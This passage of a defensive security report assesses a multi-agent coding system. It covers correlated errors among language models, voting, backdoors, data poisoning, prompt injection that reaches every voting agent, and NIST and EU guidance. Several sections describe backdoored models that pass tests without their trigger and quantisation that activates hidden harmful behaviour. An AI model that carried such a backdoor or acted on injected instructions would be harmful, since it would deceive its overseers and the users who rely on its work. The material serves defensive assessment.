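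Asking for unconventional solutions or step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how much failures overlapped, and changing the programming language had a small effect. The choice of model mattered most. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, than on ordinary inputs. This is a problem for security because attackers look for edge cases.

### How often language models make the same mistake

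*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard's roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more than others did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

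This could make better models less useful as checks on one another. The errors that two strong models still make may just be on the hardest questions, where both make the same mistake, but shared errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause.

Correlated errors reduce the number of opinions a panel really contains. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

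k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that judged 1,000 items. The formula then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Forecasting errors can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

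A vote can even be less accurate than its best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weak models as much influence as strong ones, so a smaller panel of good models might have done better.

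#### Different families, similar blind spots

The obvious remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same claims, and measured how often both accepted a false one. This rate depends on the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between the errors:

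p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests, which read the models' judgments from their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

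The formula shows why the gain is so small. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both error rates to 8% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 has the same effect. A company that swaps in a less accurate model for variety can easily lose more from the lower accuracy than it gains from the lower correlation.

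### One model family in every role

Models can also share errors when they do different jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that software companies are repeating Knight and Leveson's result by using one family of models to write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw may also miss it when reviewing or testing the code. Review by a separate organisation is no longer enough, because both organisations may use the same model or models trained on the same public code.

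A company can measure this overlap with Ghanem's test, which compares how often the reviewing agent misses the writing agent's flaws with how often it misses similar flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the reviewing agent misses 30% of the writing agent's flaws and 10% of flaws that engineers planted. The ratio is 3, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that the two agents fail independently. The ratio could also be high because the planted flaws were easier to find, so the company should give both sets to a reviewer from another model family. If that reviewer's ratio is close to 1, the original pair probably shares a blind spot.

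The argument remains a hypothesis for all three roles together. Ghanem acknowledges that the direct evidence covers only pairs of programs and models that evaluate other models. He prefers checks that use no language model, where they exist. A program that searches for memory errors, a test that runs the code, or a formal proof doesn't depend on a language model's assessment of what looks normal. Each covers only certain flaws, and none can detect that the company asked for the wrong thing.

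### Tests of diverse models under attack

The results so far concern accidental errors. Researchers in China have tested whether diversity also helps against attacks on neural networks, using DHR as their guide:

| Task | How the models differed | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs into 5 classes | Each saw a different transformation of the image, such as its edges or texture | Altered images aimed at one model | That model's accuracy could fall below 1% while others stayed above 90% |
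| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | Training pushed the models' weights apart | Altered images aimed at one of three models | The group did better than with two earlier diversity methods |
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | Training varied the data that each model learned from | Altered images aimed at all three models at once | Accuracy fell, but mostly less than with two earlier methods |
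| Sorting small images into 10 classes | Each copy learned, then unlearned, custom triggers | Three backdoor attacks | Attack success close to zero |
| Classifying short texts | Three methods each partly cleaned a backdoored model | Six backdoor attacks | Attack success of about 24%, with accuracy around 80% |
| Classifying research papers by their citations | One model repaired the links, another used the papers' features, and a third combined them | Poisoned links | Smallest loss of accuracy in most settings |

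The first result best supports Wu's premise. An attacker who alters an image searches for tiny changes that mislead one particular model, and a model that sees only edges may not react to those changes. But the test used only about 10,000 images, and the attacker didn't try to fool every model together. In the test with varied training data, the attacker did target all three models at once, and diversity still helped but gave much weaker protection.

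The backdoor test on text used ensemble distillation, which repaired a backdoored model in three different ways and then trained the original to imitate the three repaired copies. The result is a single model, so the method uses diversity during repair but takes no vote when the model is in use. All three repaired copies came from the same backdoored model, and about one triggered text in four still produced the attacker's answer. The citation test also merged its models' results instead of having them vote. It used two collections of about 2,700 and 3,300 papers and changed up to 25% of the links.

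The researchers also tried to hide a person from object detectors with a printed patch. The patch was designed to fool one model and also fooled a second, but a third still detected the person. A majority vote would have missed the person. A system that must not miss people could act on any single detection, but it would then also act on every model's false alarms.

These researchers later entered a group of detectors in a mimic-defence competition they had organised, and report that the group resisted the attacks. Contestants could examine only one of the models. Hiding the others is a sensible defence, but the result doesn't show how the group would fare against someone who knew all of its members. A company that uses well-known public models can't count on keeping them secret.

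The researchers acknowledge that their experiments tested only diversity and left the choice of replacements, the arbiter's rules and the feedback between them for later work. They also leave open whether the approach works for large language models. Their text experiments used BERT, a much smaller model that labels text instead of writing it. The coding experiments by Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues come closer to testing the approach on large language models, although they covered only diversity and voting, not rotation.

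#### Vehicle tests

A prototype for connected vehicles is closer to a complete system. It adds decoy programs with names like "CarControl", which raise an alarm as soon as an intruder runs them. It also keeps several functionally equivalent versions of software libraries, loads them at random, and rearranges the program's memory. An attack that depends on finding something at a fixed address should then fail.

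The developers report that the prototype prevented 95.9% of 122 test attacks. The attacks described include password guessing and memory errors such as stack overflows. The prototype used up to 30% more processor time and 10% more memory, and a 10-megabyte program took 10 to 50 milliseconds longer to load.

These are flaws in ordinary software, and the idea is well suited to them. Two builds of a library can do the same job with different memory layouts, and engineers know exactly which difference stops the attack. The tests provide little evidence about errors in the driving model itself. For the coding company, they support varying the platform that runs its models, but they don't show that several models will catch one another's learned mistakes.

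### Voting on free text

An arbiter can easily compare two labels, such as "approve" and "reject". Language models mostly write text, and two good answers may have hardly a word in common. They may also use similar words but differ in one "not". The coding company could handle this in several ways:

- **Restrict the question.** Models vote on a short answer, such as whether a function checks its input. The vote ignores everything else they might have said.
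- **Compare behaviour.** For code, the arbiter runs each version on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This works only if the inputs reach the flaw and the task has one correct output.
- **Have another model compare the texts.** This works for any kind of answer, but the comparing model may share the versions' mistakes, and a prompt injection in one of the answers could mislead it.

Voting on an agent's actions is harder still. Three agents can't each install a package and then vote on the result, so they have to vote on a proposed action before one program carries it out. Over a long task, their plans may also diverge for harmless reasons, and then their proposals can't be compared. It is simpler to let one agent do the work and have differently built models vote only at the important steps.

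Voting doesn't remove the danger of untrusted text either, because the input agent copies a malicious web page to every version, just as it would a harmless one. The AI Now Institute's attack worked on coding agents from two companies, so an attacker doesn't need to write a separate injection for each.

### What redundancy costs

Three models of similar price cost about three times as much to run as one, and the company has to wait for the slowest. It also has to assess three suppliers and test three sets of updates, and it may be sending private code to three places. The arbiter and scheduler need protection as well, since anyone who controls them can ignore the vote.

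Disagreements take time too. With three versions that are each wrong 10% of the time, the company could send every disagreement on a yes-or-no question to an engineer instead of letting the majority decide:

| | Errors independent | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per 1,000 decisions | 270 | 142 |
| Errors left if the engineer is always right | 1 | 50 |

When models make the same errors, the engineer has fewer disagreements to settle, so the system looks better, but many more mistakes go unnoticed. A low disagreement rate is therefore not a sign that the system is working well.

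### Choosing versions by their errors

A supplier's name is a poor guide to whether two models fail independently, so the company should measure the overlap on its own tasks. The test needs several hundred tasks with known answers, including many edge cases. If one model fails F₁ of T tasks and another fails F₂, they would share about F₁F₂/T failures if they failed independently. For example, models that fail 60 and 80 of 1,000 tasks should share about 5 failures. If they share 25, they fail together about five times as often as expected.

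*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the share of tasks that every model fails limits how accurate any vote can be, and that this share can't be calculated from pairwise correlations. If three models each fail on 10% of tasks, and any two of them both fail on 1%, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1%. In this study, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

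The company should therefore count the failures of each possible group directly. Suppose models A, B, C and D fail 60, 80, 90 and 110 of 1,000 tasks, with these results:

| Choice | Tasks with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| A alone | 60 |
| Vote of A, B and C | 65 |
| Vote of A, B and D | 40 |

The three most accurate models do worse together than the best one alone. Replacing C with D, the least accurate model, improves the vote because D's failures overlap less with the others'. The company should confirm this on new tasks, since the best of many groups may have scored well by chance, and repeat the count whenever a supplier updates a model.

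Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate requests, for example whether a function checks its input and whether it leaves its input unchecked. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once. If two models each answer yes to both, they share an error, whichever claim is true. With a correction for models' general tendency to answer yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors in text answers. The rest came from models that consistently answered yes to the false claim and no to the true one.

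These counts can't show whether two models share a backdoor, because ordinary tasks don't contain the trigger. To judge that, the company has to ask where each model and its training data came from. Models built from the same base model may all have its backdoor, and several developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### When one model is the better investment

A vote is most useful for a decision that has a short answer, could do serious harm, and leaves enough time to run several models, such as whether to approve a new package or a change to login code. The company could then let any one model block the action, as with the detector that saw the person, but it would have to accept more false alarms.

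The company should improve a single model rather than combine several if one candidate is clearly more accurate than the rest, or if the best group hardly beats it in the company's own count. If two models fail for the same reason, such as an outdated manual, giving one of them the current manual will help more than adding a third model. Running the code is often better still, and the same money might pay for tests of the writing agent's most common security mistakes.

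Confining one model is better than adding others when most of the possible harm comes from what the model is permitted to do. An agent that can't open network connections can't send out private code, even if it is mistaken or has been tricked. Three agents with full access could still all make the same mistake. The company should restrict permissions first, then pay for extra models only at the steps where an agent still needs the power to do serious damage.

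## Deciding whether the system is secure enough

An assessor has to decide from test results whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back. Much of the case for release will rest on tests in which nothing went wrong, so the assessor first needs to know how much such tests prove.

### What a clean test shows

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

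With 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the coding company accepts 200 code changes a day, that rate still allows one bad change every five days on average. A company that can tolerate only one failure in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 tasks run 30 times each, and the system usually gets the same result on every run of a task, they provide little more evidence than 100 trials would, and the limit is closer to 3%. If an engineer repairs a failure and reruns the same tasks, a clean result mainly shows that the repair works on those tasks, so the count has to start again with new tasks.

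The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a backdoor always works when its trigger appears, and the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million. The chance that 3,000 test inputs include it is about 0.3%, so the backdoored model will almost certainly pass. The assessor's claim is true for ordinary use, where the failure rate is only 0.0001%. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message and make the model fail every time. A larger test of ordinary inputs wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents, for example, behaved normally in tests without the trigger.

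A test result may not hold even for another version of the same model. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker can exploit common quantisation methods to make a model that looks harmless at full precision become harmful once it is quantised. The company should therefore test the exact version it will run.

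### Evidence and stopping results

Before testing, the company should decide which results would stop the release, because a bad result is easier to explain away when a launch date is near. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had doubts.

The table applies this to the coding company, mostly with invented results from earlier examples:

| Evidence | Result that should stop release | The coding company's result |
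|---|---|---|
| Data records and trials with planted poison | An outsider could supply as much poison as took effect in the trials | 250 planted logs created a backdoor and 100 did not, but one customer's projects supplied 900 of the 20,000 logs |
| Backdoor scans | A confirmed backdoor, or an unexplained alarm in a model that could do serious damage | No alarms, but the supplier can't say which data snapshots it used |
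| Measured spread between agents | A planted error reaches a harmful step more often than the company can tolerate | The reviewing agent accepts the error in 70% of runs, or 20% if it has to open the manual |
| Comparison with a source the system can't influence | The outside measure gets worse while the system's own measures stay steady | Engineers found serious faults in 4% of approved changes in January and 9% in June, while the approval rate stayed at 95% |
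| Error overlap among redundant models | The vote is no more accurate than its best member | Three models voting on new packages fail on 40 of 1,000 tasks, and the best one alone fails on 60 |

For the first row, passing China's 4,000-item sampling rule is not enough, because a sample that small would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus. The assessor also shouldn't average the rows into a single score, because an accurate vote on packages doesn't correct a feedback loop in the retraining data.

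#### The verdict on the coding company

The company should not release this system as it stands. One customer's projects supply more than three times as many logs as the trial needed to plant a backdoor, and faults in approved code have more than doubled. If the saved January system makes serious faults in only 4% of the June tasks, something that changed after January caused the rise, and another round of retraining could make it worse.

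The spread of errors would be a third reason to stop, but the company already has a partial remedy, which is to make the reviewing agent open the manual. If ten false claims about security reach the agent each month, it will accept about seven when it relies on the research report alone and about two when it has to open the manual. Two faults a month may be acceptable in an internal reporting tool, where engineers can take their time fixing them, but not in login code.

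A restricted release is reasonable. The company would return to the January model and memory, stop retraining, and require the reviewing agent to open the manual. Engineers would approve every new package, network connection and change to login code. Their approval matters because the vote on packages is still wrong 4% of the time and the clean scan can't rule out a backdoor from the supplier's data or that customer's earlier logs.

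The company could resume retraining once it had found the loop and limited each customer to, say, 50 logs. Two customers working together could then plant only 100 logs, which had no effect in the trials. Five could still plant 250, so the company would also have to make it hard for one attacker to open several accounts.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of a binding rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which applies only to AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the start date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as machinery. An internal team of coding agents would probably not be high-risk, but software the company sells to rank job applicants probably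 would be.

The article deals with the three risks unequally:

- **Poisoned data.** Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). This paragraph covers only attacks. Accidental pollution comes under a more general duty to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.
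- **Feedback loops.** If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The wording doesn't settle whether an agent "continues to learn" when its weights stay fixed but its memory grows.
- **Errors between agents.** The article never mentions these. The nearest it comes is the general duty of resilience, which includes errors that arise within a system or from its interaction with people or other systems.

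The rule on feedback loops is about accuracy as well as unfair treatment of people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that these loops can shift the incoming data away from what the model was trained on, which may make the model less accurate even without an attack.

Article 15 permits redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, but does not require it, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, while the Commission encourages others to develop benchmarks. Until those benchmarks exist, a company has to choose its own limits and be able to defend them. It would help to record, before testing, which results would stop the system's release.

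### What NIST's guidance adds

NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks, including data poisoning, and the defences against them. They exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, so the report leaves out accidental data pollution, ordinary errors between agents and most feedback loops. They do cover attacks on systems that keep learning, such as when attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Their short section on agents describes research on agent security as still at an early stage.

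The report is most useful to an assessor for its account of what defences can't do. Vassilev and colleagues point out that:

- Most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.
- Without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.
- Researchers often don't try hard enough to break their own defences, so a new defence can look strong until somebody else attacks it.
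- If a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can bring that behaviour out.

They still recommend testing before release, because it prevents many attacks and makes the rest harder to carry out. For high-stakes uses, they suggest that organisations may need measures beyond testing. They deliberately don't say how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, and they set no acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

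They consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. That now looks too optimistic. Carlini and colleagues had already shown how cheaply an outsider could alter public datasets, and Souly and colleagues later planted backdoors with 250 documents.

#### Newer guidance on agents

NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with a focus on attacks on agents and a new index of them. The public can comment until 18 December, so the text may change. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems. By late October, however, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only an outline for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" in these titles means AI in general, since a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use the new term.)

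*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is more immediately useful. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also suit companies that use them. The practices include limiting agents to intended channels of communication, building ways to stop an agent quickly, and holding drills.

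The document covers agents that exceed their instructions. If an agent acts on a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, NIST, NSA and CISA count the action as "instructed" and do not treat it as the primary cause of a "control incident". Its limits on communication are meant to prevent unauthorised coordination, not the spread of unintentional errors, and none of the ten practices is specifically about feedback loops. In the first hour of an incident, the coding company may not know whether an agent is malfunctioning or following an attacker's instructions, so it needs one response plan for both.

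None of these texts gives a full method for assessing a team of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents to a US government request for comments widely agreed that established security practices still matter but need adapting to agents. The paper summarizes opinions and sets no requirements. China's governance framework, discussed earlier, is also voluntary.

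#### Why approval can't be permanent

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that gets past the guardrails, or how long the search would take. It concerns guardrails that have to tell harmful prompts from acceptable ones. Removing an agent's network access doesn't depend on recognising a harmful prompt, so it can still limit the damage when a guardrail fails.

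In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST recommended constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit damage and recover quickly. An attack then takes more resources, ideally more than the attacker has. These recommendations support treating a decision to release a system as temporary, even if the system passed every test.

### What must be ready before release

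To allow tracing, the company should log the messages each agent read and the tools it used, in addition to the source records and tags described earlier. It should also keep the training data, because without it the company cannot do what Vassilev and colleagues call "poison forensics", which traces a detected attack back to the malicious training examples. The logs should leave out passwords and access keys, and the agents should not have permission to alter the logs.

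**A saved clean state** is the restore point described earlier, plus the installed packages and settings. One copy is not enough. If poisoned logs entered in March and the company discovers them in August, restoring a copy from June will bring back the backdoor. The company should keep several dated copies where no agent can write to them, and practise restoring one before release.

**The company should have a way to disconnect an agent or data source.** A program outside the agents' control should be able to stop an agent's running tasks, revoke its credentials and block its messages. When the company disconnects a data source, it also has to stop agents from retrieving copies already in memory. It should decide in advance how the remaining agents will work. For example, if it disconnects the research agent, the writing agent could use a saved set of manuals or stop until an engineer takes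 over.

The company should name the person who may order a disconnection and agree with its model supplier on who investigates what. These responsibilities are still unsettled across the industry. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work.

**Events that trigger a new assessment.** The company needn't repeat every test after every change:

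| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A new, retrained or quantised model | Ordinary tasks, backdoor scans, the spread of errors, and error overlap with any other models in a vote |
| A new data source, tool or permission | The system map, prompt injection, and the spread of errors from the new entry point |
| A change in which agents read one another | The spread of errors in the new arrangement |
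| More faults in blind reviews than the agreed limit | The saved system on current tasks, then each return path |
| An incident, a near miss or a supplier's warning | Everything the affected part can reach on the map |

The approval should also expire, perhaps six months after release. Even if the company has changed nothing by then, attackers may have found new ways to word a prompt injection, and the agents' memory will contain notes that nobody has tested.
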